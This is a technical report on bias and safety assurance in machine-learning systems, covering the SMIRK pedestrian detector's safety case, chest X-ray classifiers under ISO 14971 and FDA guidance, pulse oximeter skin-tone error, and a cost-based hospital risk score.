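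SMIRK's detailed requirements include a miss rate of at most 7% within 50 m and at most one false positive per 1,000 images within 80 m. During a formal inspection, reviewers added a requirement that the system recognise pedestrians regardless of size and appearance. But the pose requirement covers only upright people, so the safety case does not require SMIRK to brake for a wheelchair user.

### Balanced data without a child to learn from

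Borg and colleagues gave fairness a high priority. They required the data to represent every type of pedestrian in the operating conditions and to ensure fairness by gender and age. They took the list of types from the simulator's catalogue of figures, which had men and women in casual and business clothes, a male road worker and a boy. The dataset therefore covered every type by definition, even though it had no girls, female road workers or people with prams.

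The team used eight pedestrian figures and ran each through the same 616 scripted scenarios. One of the eight was a child (12.5%), close to the share of children and young adults among pedestrians killed by vehicles in Sweden (12%). The team made the share of women higher than their share of deaths to reduce possible gender bias.

These proportions describe the whole dataset. The team then divided the figures between training and testing so that no figure appeared in both.

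| Data | Figures |
|---|---|
| Training and tuning | Man in casual clothes, woman in business-casual clothes, man in business clothes |
| Internal test | Woman in casual clothes, man in business-casual clothes |
| Final test | Woman in business clothes, male road worker, child |

The training data therefore contained no children, and the balance check on the whole dataset did not reveal this. It made sense to divide the simulator's pedestrian figures between the training and test data, because they vary so little that using the same one in both would have made the test too easy. But a balance requirement for a real product should apply to the training data and the test data separately.

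### Results by type of pedestrian

Engineers who had not worked on the model ran the final test. The table gives the results for each figure, with miss rates calculated from the published counts.

| Figure | Images with the figure | Missed by the detector alone | Missed with the safety cage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman in business clothes | 67,569 | 74 (0.1%) | 87 (0.1%) |
| Road worker | 67,609 | 54 (0.1%) | 2,600 (3.8%) |
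| Child | 67,534 | 4,126 (6.1%) | 4,329 (6.4%) |

The child has the highest miss rate, but nearly all of these misses occurred more than 80 m away, where a 1.2 m child is only about 13 pixels tall in SMIRK's camera image. These misses hardly matter for braking, because SMIRK does not need to react more than four seconds ahead, and a car at 70 km/h covers 78 m in that time. Within 80 m, the complete system missed the child in 0.6% of images. This is a good result for a model trained without images of children, though detection is much easier in the simulator's empty green fields than on a street.

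Borg and colleagues called children the most troublesome group and showed that SMIRK met its main performance requirements for them. They should have done the same check for the road worker. With the safety cage on, SMIRK had 2,927 misses within 50 m, of which 249 were of the child and at most 87 of the woman, leaving at least 2,591 of the road worker. Each pedestrian figure went through the same scenarios, so the road worker should appear in about 29,000 images at this distance. That gives a miss rate of about 9%, which is above the 7% limit even though the overall rate was 3.2%.

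The detector found the worker as reliably as the woman, so the safety cage caused the problem. The cage is an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then reconstructs it. It reconstructs images similar to its training data well, and SMIRK rejects any image whose reconstruction error is too large. The autoencoder had been trained on three people in ordinary clothes, so it probably reconstructed work clothes poorly. The internal test did not reveal the problem because its two figures also wore casual or business clothes. In that test, the cage raised the number of misses within 50 m only from 173 to 193.

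Once the cage rejects an object, SMIRK continues to ignore it. If the cage rejected 2% of images at random, an approach lasting 20 images would include at least one rejection 33% of the time. A per-image miss rate can therefore understate the danger to the worker.

Removing the cage would not solve the problem. The detector produced 2.1 false positives per 1,000 images without it, twice the permitted number, and only 0.15 with it. Burton suggests training a model to avoid false negatives even if this produces some false positives, because later checks can remove false positives more easily. But these checks can also create new false negatives and concentrate them in one group, as in SMIRK. The developers could add road workers to the autoencoder's training data, but they would then need to test the cage on other unfamiliar people, such as someone in a long raincoat.

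The cage also affects a requirement about successive images. The written requirement allows SMIRK to miss a pedestrian more than once in at most 1% of five-image sequences, but the team applied a limit of 3% in the results. The complete system missed a pedestrian more than once in 2.3% of sequences, which meets the 3% limit but not the 1% limit. The rate for the detector alone was 0.13%.

### What the safety case leaves unargued

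None of SMIRK's requirements limits the difference between groups. Within 50 m, SMIRK's miss rate is more than eight percentage points higher for the worker than for the woman, so it would fail if the 2% limit that Abbaspour and colleagues set for different kinds of road applied to pedestrians.

Borg and colleagues also gave every simulated pedestrian the same radar signature, so a child reflects as much as an adult. This removes a disadvantage that real children have, because SMIRK's camera model examines an object only after the radar has detected it. A real child with a weaker echo might reach the camera check late, and tests in this simulator could not reveal the delay.

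The team tested the whole braking system in 25 pedestrian scenarios, chosen from 2,430 possible combinations to include every pair of values. SMIRK braked at the first opportunity in all of them and avoided a collision in 23. Both collisions involved women. One ran towards a fast car from 20 m away, and the other started only 15 m from the car. No other figure faced the same scenarios, so the results do not allow a comparison between groups, and the collisions aren't evidence of bias.

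Outsiders can find these gaps because the safety case is open, which is rare for a braking system. In *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles*, Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues (2025) criticise AMLAS more generally for relying on manual work and calling for evidence that is hard to produce and validate. They also note that Goal Structuring Notation diagrams show how an argument fits together but give little help in judging whether the evidence is good enough.

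Chen and colleagues prefer a framework called Assurance 2.0, in which engineers write possible objections, or "defeaters", into the argument and must answer them or accept the remaining risk. In SMIRK's case, a useful defeater would have been "the safety cage may reject people whose clothes are missing from the training data", which the final test would have confirmed.

### How much a test can prove about a small group

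The figure of 3,000 trials for the warehouse robot follows from a general rule about tests without a single miss. If a system fails with probability p in each of n independent tests, the probability of no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a perfect result would occur only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, and the bound is therefore about 3/n.

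Suppose a detector finds everyone in 10,000 independent images of pedestrians. The upper bound on its overall miss rate is then 0.03%. If 2% of the images show wheelchair users, the bound for them rests on only 200 images and is 1.5%, which is 50 times as high. A test with no misses is therefore consistent with a system that misses one wheelchair user in 70.

Successive video frames are nearly identical, so they provide less evidence than the same number of independent images. SMIRK's 67,534 images of the child come from 616 runs, or about 110 images per run. A standard correction divides the number of images by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of images per run and r is the correlation between results within a run. With a correlation of 0.5, the images would be equivalent to only about 1,200 independent ones. All the images of the child also show the same boy in jeans and a sweatshirt,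 so more runs with him would not test whether the model can detect a girl in a dress.

The tests of the whole system support much weaker claims. Four of SMIRK's 25 pedestrian scenarios involved the child and four involved the road worker. So few tests require the exact formula, which gives an upper bound of 53% on the failure rate for each.

Engineers can reduce the data they need by testing components separately. In a simplified example from Werling and colleagues, a car brakes if at least two of its three sensors detect a pedestrian. In 1,000 encounters, the sensors miss zero, one and two pedestrians respectively. The estimated failure probability of each sensor is (misses + 1)/(encounters + 2). If the sensors fail independently, the whole system fails about 1.1 times in 100,000. Engineers who tested only the complete system would need about 100,000 successful stops to demonstrate this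 rate.

The benefit is much smaller for a rare group. If 20 of the 1,000 encounters involve children and no sensor misses any of them, each sensor's estimated failure probability for children is 1/22, or 4.5%. The estimate for the whole system is then 0.6%, more than 500 times the estimate for all pedestrians. Even this estimate assumes that the sensors fail independently, which is doubtful for children because their small size affects all three.

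## Chest X-ray classifiers and medical-device risk management

Software that reads chest X-rays misses disease more often in some groups of patients than in others, and a patient it wrongly labels healthy may wait too long for treatment. Researchers have measured these gaps repeatedly but disagree about what causes them. Manufacturers must control the resulting risk whatever its cause, usually by following ISO 14971, the international standard on risk management for medical devices.

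### The 2021 study of underdiagnosis

In *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021) trained classifiers on each of three public American collections of chest X-rays and on all three combined.

| Collection | Images | Patients | Characteristics recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR (a Boston hospital) | 371,858 | 65,079 | Sex, age, race or ethnicity, insurance |
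| CheXpert (Stanford Hospital) | 223,648 | 64,740 | Sex, age |
| ChestX-ray14 (National Institutes of Health) | 112,120 | 30,805 | Sex, age |

Each network learned to predict a list of diseases and a separate label, "no finding", for images that show none of them. It received only the image, without the patient's age, sex or race. The team then measured the underdiagnosis rate, the share of ill patients whom the network labels "no finding". The team calls this a false positive rate because "no finding" is the positive output, but it is the same quantity as a pedestrian detector's miss rate.

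In MIMIC-CXR, the models missed disease more often in women, people under 20, Black patients, Hispanic patients and people on Medicaid, the public insurance for Americans with low incomes. The rate was often higher still for patients in two of these groups. The models missed disease more often in Hispanic women than in white women, and the highest rates were among under-20s who were also female, Black or on Medicaid. Women and younger patients also had the highest rates in CheXpert and in the combined data.

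ChestX-ray14 showed the opposite, with the highest rates among men and people over 80. The result for the over-80s comes from only 37 images. The dataset also comes from a research hospital that admits patients for illnesses its doctors are studying, so it may not resemble an ordinary hospital's records.

In most comparisons, the groups with more missed disease had fewer false alarms. A model that was simply less accurate for a group would make more errors of both kinds. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues therefore conclude that the models were selectively labeling these patients healthy. In a hospital that used such a model for triage, patients whose disease it missed would go to the back of the queue.

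### Gaps in newer models

Many newer systems are vision-language models, which learn from X-rays paired with text. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (2025) repeated the "no finding" test on one of them. In MIMIC-CXR, the underdiagnosis rates for women over 80 and women aged 18 to 40 differed by around 20 percentage points. Each group had more than 25,000 members, so chance cannot explain the difference.

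The evidence on sex and race is less uniform. *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays* (2025) compared six models built on CLIP, a method for matching images with text, and found gaps between age groups but more even results for other characteristics. *Multi Anatomy X-Ray Foundation Model* (2025) tested several models by sex and age, and most showed some bias. The exception, DINOv2, had no significant gaps between groups but also had the lowest median score.

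Hospitals may also use agents, in which a language model calls several specialised X-ray tools and combines their answers. *DUCX* (2026) divides an agent's unfairness into three parts: which tools it uses for which patients, how it moves from one tool to the next, and how the language model reasons about the results. An agent could therefore treat patient groups differently even if every tool were equally accurate for all of them.

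*Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) controls for differences in disease between patient groups. The researchers divided patients by sex and into three age bands, then drew 72 images with and 72 without each of seven findings from every group, for a total of 6,048. Each finding is therefore equally common in every group. The small samples make the estimates less precise. If a model misses 20% of the cases of one finding in one group, the margin of error with 72 images is about nine percentage points. The researchers had to leave out pneumonia because the 112,120 images in ChestX-ray14 included only five cases in men over 80.

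Gaps between age groups have clearly persisted through the change of technology. Only a test of a particular new model can show whether it disadvantages women or Black patients.

### Four explanations

| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Unrepresentative data: the training set has too few images of a group | The smallest groups have the highest miss rates, and adding images of them narrows the gap |
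| Biased labels: the recorded diagnoses are wrong more often for some groups | The gap changes when experts relabel the test images using better evidence |
| Differences in disease: groups differ in how many people are ill, or with what | The gap shrinks when every group in the test has the same diseases in the same proportions |
| Shortcuts: the model infers race, sex or age and uses it as a clue | The gap changes at a hospital where the link between group and disease is different |

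Unrepresentative data can cause a gap. *Gender imbalance in medical imaging datasets produces biased classifiers for computer-aided diagnosis* (Larrazabal et al., 2020) varied the proportion of women in the training images and found that performance fell for whichever sex was underrepresented. But this only partly explains the 2021 results. It fits the results for people under 20, who supplied just 2% of the images in MIMIC-CXR, but not those for women, who supplied 48% and still had the higher miss rate. Black patients supplied nearly six times as many images as Asian patients, yet the 2021 study lists Black patients, and not Asian patients, as underdiagnosed.

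The labels are a weak point because software extracted them from radiologists' reports, and Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues note that nobody had checked whether it works equally well for all groups. Doctors also underdiagnose some groups, and a model can learn their errors. In a 2022 reply, *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis by machine learning algorithms*, Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker argued that the study could not distinguish a biased model from biased data, because its test images came from the same collections as its training images and shared their faults.

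Suppose a model misses 10% of ill patients in two groups of 1,200, with 200 people ill in the first group and 600 in the second. The labelling software wrongly marks 2% of the healthy people in each group as ill, and the model correctly passes all of them as healthy. In the first group, 20 correct results count as misses, which raises the measured miss rate to 18% (40 of 220). In the second, 12 do, which raises it only to 12% (72 of 612). The model and the labelling software have the same error rates in both groups, but the healthier group appears to be underdiagnosed more often.

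Differences in the mix of diseases can also create a gap in miss rates between groups. Underdiagnosed patients in the 2021 study were more likely than other ill patients to have a lung lesion and less likely to have fluid around the lung. If a model misses 30% of lesions and 5% of fluid cases in every group, it will miss 10% of ill patients in a group where 20% have lesions and the rest have fluid. It will miss 20% in a group where 60% have lesions. Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023) adjusted their test sets for such population differences in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, and part of the gap disappeared.

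The shortcut explanation starts from the finding that models can predict patients' self-reported race from X-rays and other scans. *Possible Bias in Supervised Deep Learning Algorithms for CT Lung Nodule Detection*, a review, describes experiments by Banerjee and colleagues in which models did this even from images so degraded that experts no longer recognised them as medical. The information was present in every region of the image, so developers cannot crop it out.

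A model that can infer a patient's group may not use that information, but using it can improve predictions when disease is more common in one group. Suppose 40% of older patients and 10% of younger ones are ill, and that ill and healthy people are equally likely to produce a particular unclear image. The best estimate of the chance of disease given that image is then 40% for an older patient and 10% for a younger one. If the alarm threshold is 30%, the model will flag the older patient and pass the younger. Across many patients, this produces more missed cases and fewer false alarms in the younger group. The 2021 study found this pattern, which is therefore weak evidence that a model has amplified doctors' prejudices.

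Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, found that models do take demographic shortcuts. Correcting for them closed the fairness gaps at the original hospital, but often not at others. Models that encoded less demographic information tended to be fairer at new hospitals, which fits the prediction.

These causes can operate together, and they call for different remedies. For example, adding images of young patients will not correct faulty labels. A difference in prevalence does not make the gap acceptable. In the 2021 study, a "no finding" result was more reliable for women and younger people because fewer of them were ill, but that does not help the patients whose disease was missed. This is another case of the conflict between fairness measures that TR 24027 touches on. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues argue that miss rates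 should be equal despite differences in prevalence. For a triage system this seems the right aim, provided that developers reach it by finding more disease.

### Levelling down

Equalizing miss rates can also make patients worse off. Suppose a model misses 10% of ill patients in one group and 20% in another, with 1,000 ill patients in each. Developers could close the gap by degrading the model until it misses 20% in both, which philosophers call levelling down. Another 100 people would then go undiagnosed, and nobody in the worse-served group would benefit.

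Developers who try to equalize error rates between groups can make a model worse for one group without intending to. Each decision threshold produces a miss rate and a false alarm rate, and plotting these pairs for every threshold gives a curve for each group. Two groups can have equal rates of both errors only where their curves meet. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues explain that if the curves don't meet at a useful point, developers would have to add random errors to the better-served group's results to equalize the rates.

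Equalising only the miss rate is easier, because developers can give each group its own threshold. But the false alarm rates may then move further apart, and the hospital has to know each patient's group. The categories in MIMIC-CXR (two sexes, five age bands, six racial or ethnic groups and three kinds of insurance) make 180 combinations, many with too few patients to set a reliable threshold.

Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues (2022) tested nine methods in *Improving the Fairness of Chest X-ray Classifiers*. Those that achieved equality between groups did so by worsening performance for every group. Zietlow, Lohaus and colleagues (2022) reported much the same for non-medical images in *Leveling Down in Computer Vision*, with performance falling most for the groups the model had served best.

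The main alternative is the minimax fairness that TR 24027 mentions. If M is the miss rate in group g for a model f, developers choose the model that achieves

min over f of [max over g of M(f, g)].

This rule ranks a model with miss rates of 10% and 20% for two groups no higher than one with 20% for both groups, because the worst rate is the same. Developers therefore need a second rule, such as rejecting any change that raises a group's miss rate without lowering the worst one. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell, 2023) proposes minimum standards instead. For example, a regulator might require a model to detect at least 90% of ill patients in every group, which a developer could not satisfy by harming the best-served group.

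Methods that aim to help the worst-served group have had modest results so far. In the chest X-ray experiments, they did no better than balancing the training data. Zietlow and colleagues had more success improving performance for disadvantaged groups with artificial training examples.

The objection to levelling down applies fully only when the loss benefits no one. Triage can be different because a radiologist can read only so many images an hour. If the software flags more patients from one group, others wait longer. Some loss to the better-served group may then be fair if it means finding more disease in the other.

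### A missed pneumothorax under ISO 14971

A pneumothorax is air trapped between the lung and the chest wall, which can collapse the lung and, in severe cases, stop the circulation. Suppose a hospital installs software that moves suspected cases to the front of the radiologist's queue, and the software misses 5% of cases in most patients but 15% in young women.

| Term in ISO 14971 | Meaning | In this example |
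|---|---|---|
| Hazard | A potential source of harm | A wrong output: "no pneumothorax" |
| Hazardous situation | People's exposure to a hazard | A young woman with a pneumothorax waits in the ordinary queue |
| Harm | Injury or damage to health, property or the environment | Her lung collapses further, or her heart stops |
| Risk control | A measure that reduces the risk or keeps it within limits | A maximum waiting time for every emergency X-ray |
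| Residual risk | The risk that remains after the controls | Some patients still deteriorate before anyone reads the image |

The manufacturer starts with the intended use and foreseeable misuse. Here a radiologist is supposed to read every image, but staff might come to treat an unflagged one as normal. The manufacturer then identifies the features of the device that affect safety. One is its reliance on chest drains, the tubes doctors insert to treat a pneumothorax. All six models in *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays* did worse on images without drains. Patients with drains are already being treated, so the software would be weakest for untreated patients, who need it most.

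Risk estimation multiplies the probability of the hazardous situation by the probability that it leads to harm. If 2% of emergency X-rays in every group show a pneumothorax, there are 200 cases per 10,000 X-rays. The software misses 10 of those 200 cases in most groups and 30 in young women. If the resulting delay seriously injures 4% of the patients whose pneumothorax is missed, the risk is 0.4 serious injuries per 10,000 X-rays in most groups and 1.2 in young women.

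The manufacturer then compares these figures with a limit it has set in advance, such as one injury per 10,000 X-rays. If young women account for a fifth of the images, the average risk is 0.56 injuries per 10,000 and the device passes, even though the risk for young women alone is above the limit. ISO 14971 lets the manufacturer set the limit, and the manufacturer also decides whether to estimate the risk by group.

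ISO 14971 ranks risk controls in the same order as IEC 61508, starting with safe design, which here could mean retraining the model with more drain-free images of young women. As a protective measure, the system could alert staff when any emergency X-ray has waited an hour. If this cut the share of missed patients who suffer serious injury from 4% to 1%, the risk would fall to 0.3 per 10,000 for young women and 0.1 for others. Both risks would be within the limit, although the risk for young women would still be three times as high. A warning in the manual that the software is less reliable for young women would be the weakest control, because it depends on a busy radiologist remembering it.

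Risk controls can create new risks, which the manufacturer must also assess. For example, a lower threshold would find more cases but raise more false alarms, so urgent patients could wait behind healthy ones. The manufacturer then weighs the overall residual risk against the benefits, and this balance also differs for each group. Patients the software flags are seen sooner, but those it misses may wait longer than they would have without it because others have moved ahead of them. After launch, the manufacturer should record the number of missed patients and their sex and age.

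### Guidance on machine learning

ISO 14971 covers all medical devices, and manufacturers wanted more detail on machine learning. The Association for the Advancement of Medical Instrumentation (AAMI) published its report TIR34971 in March 2023, according to Greenlight Guru's *Machine Learning, AI and Risk Management* (2023). BSI issued the British counterpart, BS/AAMI 34971. The guidance tells manufacturers to consider bias when they identify hazards, including bias from patient selection, confounding variables and proxies, such as the chest drain that stands in for the disease in the pneumothorax example.

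ISO published an international successor, ISO/TS 24971-2, in June 2026. It adds no requirements to ISO 14971 and follows that standard's clauses in order. One annex explains bias, and another gives examples of hazards. In the final draft, ISO distinguishes a model's acceptance criteria from the criteria for acceptable risk and, as in TR 24027, advises manufacturers to set the model's acceptance criteria before development. A model might meet a target of 90% detection and still pose an unacceptable risk if the 10% it misses are mostly people who deteriorate quickly.

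NSF's *Medical device manufacturers working with machine learning finally have an ISO-level companion* (2026), a review by a certification organisation, praises the specification's table of hazards. The table has 15 rows, including bias and overtrust, and each links a hazard to a sequence of events, a harm and possible controls. But the specification seldom explains how to measure a problem or how much of it is too much. For example, it mentions the sample size for target populations but doesn't show how to calculate one. A manufacturer could therefore list bias in the risk file and cite the right clause, but still test the device on only a few young women.

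The specification also excludes devices that use large language models or generative AI. NSF considers this boundary unclear because such models are a form of machine learning. Some of the vision-language models with gaps between age groups could fall outside the specification, depending on how a manufacturer describes them.

### Evidence the FDA asks for

*Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), a draft from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), recommends that manufacturers follow ISO 14971 and an earlier version of AAMI's guidance. The draft counts the effects of delayed treatment as harm, so its scope includes a pneumothorax found three hours late.

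Manufacturers should report performance by sex, age, race, ethnicity, disease characteristics, clinical site and equipment. The FDA warns that poor performance in a subgroup, which an average can mask, could make a device unsafe for those patients. The agency may then narrow the population for which the manufacturer can sell the device. This restriction protects the excluded patients from wrong results but leaves them without the device, so it is a poor substitute for fixing the model.

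The draft's requirements for sample size are less strict. A manufacturer that makes a specific claim about a subgroup needs enough patients to support it statistically. Otherwise, the FDA asks only for "reasonable numbers" in each subgroup. If a test includes 20 ill patients from a group and the software misses two, the estimated miss rate is 10%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1% to 32%, which is too wide to show whether the group is at three times the risk. Manufacturers without demographic data have to explain why they lack it and how they have controlled the resulting risk.

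Test data should also generally come from different hospitals than the training data, and the FDA suggests that at least three varied American sites may be appropriate. Testing this way is more likely to catch a model that relies on a shortcut specific to the training hospitals, which an ordinary test could miss, before the model reaches patients.

The other concerns software that rejects poor-quality images, much as SMIRK's safety cage rejects unfamiliar objects. The rejected images may be the difficult ones, so the FDA advises manufacturers to repeat the analysis, counting every rejected image as an error. Suppose an app for skin disease detects 95% of cases in the images it accepts, but rejects 10% of images of light skin and 30% of images of dark skin. If the rejected images count as errors, the app detects 86% of cases on light skin and 67% on dark skin.

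These are recommendations, and in October 2026 they were still a draft. The FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* listed the final version as a second-tier priority. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reported that it has since moved up to the top tier for fiscal 2027. The agency also plans draft guidance on generative AI, following a discussion paper it issued in August.

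### Pulse oximeters and the algorithms that read them

A biased sensor can make an otherwise unbiased model give biased results. A pulse oximeter shines light through a fingertip to estimate how much oxygen the blood carries. Skin pigment also absorbs light, and the device can overestimate oxygen in people with darker skin. Sjoding, Dickson and colleagues (2020), in *Racial Bias in Pulse Oximetry Measurement*, compared readings with blood samples from hospital patients. When the oximeter showed a saturation of 92% to 96%, the true value was below 88% in 11.7% of measurements from Black patients and 3.6% of those from white patients.

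Every algorithm that uses an oximeter reading inherits its error. British hospitals use the National Early Warning Score to detect deteriorating patients. It gives three points for an oxygen saturation of 91% or less and one point for 94% or 95%. Suppose a patient's true saturation is 91%, the oximeter shows 94%, and other measurements contribute four points. The score should be seven, which calls for an emergency response, but it comes out as five, and the patient gets a less urgent response.

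A trained model has the same problem, but it is harder to see. If most patients in its training data have light skin, the model will learn what a reading of 94% usually means for them. More data from the same oximeters may not help, because developers cannot tell from a reading alone that it is too high. If they also use oximeter readings to decide which patients count as short of oxygen, the error enters the labels, and a test against those labels will not detect it. Manufacturers should therefore list the oximeter's error as a cause of hazardous situations in their risk analysis, and test the whole chain against blood samples from patients with different skin tones.

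The usual accuracy figure for oximeters can hide the problem. It is the root-mean-square error, A, in percentage points of saturation:

A² = (mean error)² + (scatter around the mean)².

The FDA's 2013 guidance on pulse oximeters sets a limit of 3 percentage points on root-mean-square error for most sensors. It recommends that at least two participants, or 15% of the total, whichever is larger, have dark skin. Suppose a device is tested on ten participants, two of whom have dark skin, and its readings have a standard deviation of 1.5 points within each group. The readings have no mean error for the other eight but are 3 points too high on average for the two with dark skin. The root-mean-square error for those two is √(9 + 2.25), or about 3.4 points, which is over the limit. The device still passes because the error for all ten together is 2.0 points.

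In January 2025 the FDA proposed stricter tests in a draft, *Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes* (2025). Manufacturers would have to recruit more participants, classify their skin tone on the ten-shade Monk Skin Tone scale and also measure it objectively, according to the Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society. Devices that perform comparably across skin tones would carry a prominent statement on the label. Undark (2025) reports that makers of existing oximeters could submit data for a review that the FDA aims to finish within 30 days, and that the agency would publish a list of reviewed devices.

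Researchers first reported skin-tone bias in pulse oximeters nearly 40 years ago, according to *Shortcomings of new FDA pulse oximetry guidelines*, Medical Brief's summary of a critique by Lipnick and colleagues. The critique welcomes the FDA's draft guidelines but warns that they could have unintended consequences unless the agency refines them. Some manufacturers have acted before the guidelines are final. The FDA has cleared a Philips sensor with a reported error of 1.6% across diverse skin tones, according to *Philips Earns FDA 510(k) Clearance for Next-Generation Reusable SpO₂ Clip Sensor* (Pennic, 2026). A hospital would need the error for each skin-tone group to know whether any bias remains.

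The FDA listed the oximeter guidance only as "under construction" for fiscal 2026. For fiscal 2027 it is a second-tier priority, which Taylor explains means the agency will publish it if resources permit. Until it is published, the 2013 guidance stays in place, including its minimum of two participants with dark skin.

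## A hospital risk score examined with system hazard analysis

X-ray classifiers and pulse oximeters are less accurate for some patients than for others. A risk score that American hospitals use had a different fault. It was designed to predict the cost of each patient's care, and did so about equally well for Black and white patients, but hospitals treated the predicted cost as a measure of how much care the patient needed.

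### Who got extra help

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied the score at a large academic hospital. Hospitals use such scores to choose patients for "high-risk care management", which gives people with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments. By industry estimates, these scores cover about 200 million people in the United States each year.

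The sample consisted of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white insured primary care patients from 2013 to 2015. Each year the hospital automatically identified patients who scored above the 97th percentile as candidates for the programme. If a patient scored above the 55th percentile, it sent their doctor background information and asked whether the programme would help the patient. Only 1.3% of the yearly records ended in enrolment.

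At the 97th percentile of the risk score, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8, so a Black patient had to be sicker than a white patient to get the same score. Blood pressure readings and laboratory tests for diabetes, kidney failure, cholesterol and anaemia showed the same pattern.

Obermeyer and colleagues then simulated a ranking without this gap. They replaced healthier white patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the Black and white patients at the threshold were equally ill. Black patients' share of those above the 97th percentile rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. No one could expect a real score to achieve this, because the simulation uses illnesses that the hospital could only count afterwards.

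A test of demographic parity would have made the score wrongly appear to favour Black patients. Black patients accounted for 11.9% of the yearly records but 17.7% of those above the 97th percentile. About 4.5% of Black patients' records and 2.8% of white patients' were above that cutoff, because Black patients were much sicker on average.

Earlier research estimates that the gaps in blood pressure and blood sugar correspond to differences in death rates of about 8% and 30%. The patients the score passed over therefore had serious physical illnesses, but the study does not show how many of them got worse because they missed the programme. Under the narrow definition of harm, injury is likely but unmeasured. The wide definition already counts the unequal access as a loss.

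### A good prediction of the wrong quantity

The score used the previous year's insurance claims, including diagnoses, medicines and costs, along with details such as age and sex. The developer left race out. The score was trained to predict total medical spending in the following year.

Spending depends on how ill people are and how much care they get. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients' care cost $1,801 less per year than White patients'. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including difficulties with transport, the demands of work and childcare, lower trust in the health system, and doctors' attitudes to Black patients.

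Suppose that each chronic condition leads to $2,000 of spending for white patients and $1,600 for Black patients. A perfect forecast of $8,000 then means four conditions for a white patient and five for a Black patient. If R is the score, C the cost, H the number of conditions and E an average, the hospital's data showed that

E[C | R, Black] ≈ E[C | R, white], but E[H | R, Black] > E[H | R, white].

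An auditor who checked the score against costs, the target it was built to predict, would have found almost nothing wrong. In the top 5% of scores, for example, average costs were $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients.

To measure the effect of the label, the researchers trained three new models that differed only in what they predicted. The table describes the top 3% of patients in each ranking.

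| Label | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Changing the label from cost to illness nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the group. This result is a better guide than the 46.5% figure to what a developer could achieve, because these models used only information available in advance. However, the group then accounted for less of the hospital's spending.

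Doctors corrected little of the bias. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. If doctors had chosen at random among patients with similar scores, the share would have been 18.3%, and the difference was not statistically significant. If they had instead picked the patients with the worst predicted health at each score level, the share would have been 26.9%.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and confirmed the result. At equal scores, Black patients in its data had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients. A new label that combined health with cost cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758. Obermeyer and colleagues describe plans to build on this in a future version of the product but do not report a release.

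### Why this was a systematic failure

Under IEC 61508, this was a systematic failure caused by the requirement to predict cost. More claims data or a more powerful model would have improved the cost predictions without closing the gap in health. A second model trained on the same label would have produced similar scores.

Khlaaf (2023) argues in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* that AI developers often confuse safety with a system doing what they intended. In safety engineering, analysts also ask what harm a system can do while it meets its specification. The risk score is a clear example because no part of it had to malfunction for it to cause harm.

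The manufacturer had reasons for choosing cost. Insurers already record it, the programmes are meant partly to save money, and the Society of Actuaries had judged ten widely used scores by how well they predicted it. But the programmes mainly prevent medical crises, and they increase some other spending, such as home health care, so avoidable cost would have been a better choice than total cost, even for a hospital that cared only about money.

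Even a perfect measure of illness would not show which patients benefit most from extra care. Hospitals assume that the sickest do, but some may be too ill for it to help much. Testing this assumption requires evidence about the effect of the programme.

### Later analyses of cost-based scores

*Understanding racial bias in health using the Medical Expenditure Panel Survey data* (2019), which appeared within weeks of the original study, found the same kind of bias in models trained on a nationally representative survey and reduced it considerably with simple corrections. Together with the manufacturer's test, this makes it unlikely that the problem was limited to one hospital.

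The risk score was biased even though race was not one of its inputs, and adding race would not necessarily have helped. *Patient-Centered Appraisal of Race-Free Clinical Risk Assessment* (2021) quotes a warning from a guide by Obermeyer and others that a model with a biased target will be biased whatever inputs it uses.

The inputs can still make the problem better or worse. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, worked out when a developer should leave one out. Let Y be the true target, Y′ the substitute, X the inputs already in the model and Z a possible addition. In a model that is linear in Z, leaving Z out improves the prediction of Y if

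Cov(Y, Z | X) and Cov(Y′, Z | X) have opposite signs on average.

Distance from the hospital might meet this condition. If two patients have the same past spending, the one who lives further away may be sicker, because illness had to be worse to prompt the same number of visits. That patient may also spend less next year, because the journey is still long. Adding distance would then improve the forecast of cost but worsen the ranking by need. In an earlier version of the paper, the researchers trained models on Obermeyer's cost data and tested whether the models could identify patients who would have at least three chronic diseases. They concluded that leaving out some predictors can make a score both more accurate and fairer.

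Counting chronic conditions can also understate need in the same groups as cost does, because someone who rarely sees a doctor may have undiagnosed diabetes. *Counterfactual Prediction Under Outcome Measurement Error* (2023) calls the count "itself imperfect" but uses it to check the cost label. The cost label's false positive and false negative rates differed substantially between patients who had enrolled in the programme and those who had not, so a developer could not repair the cost data by applying the same correction to everyone.

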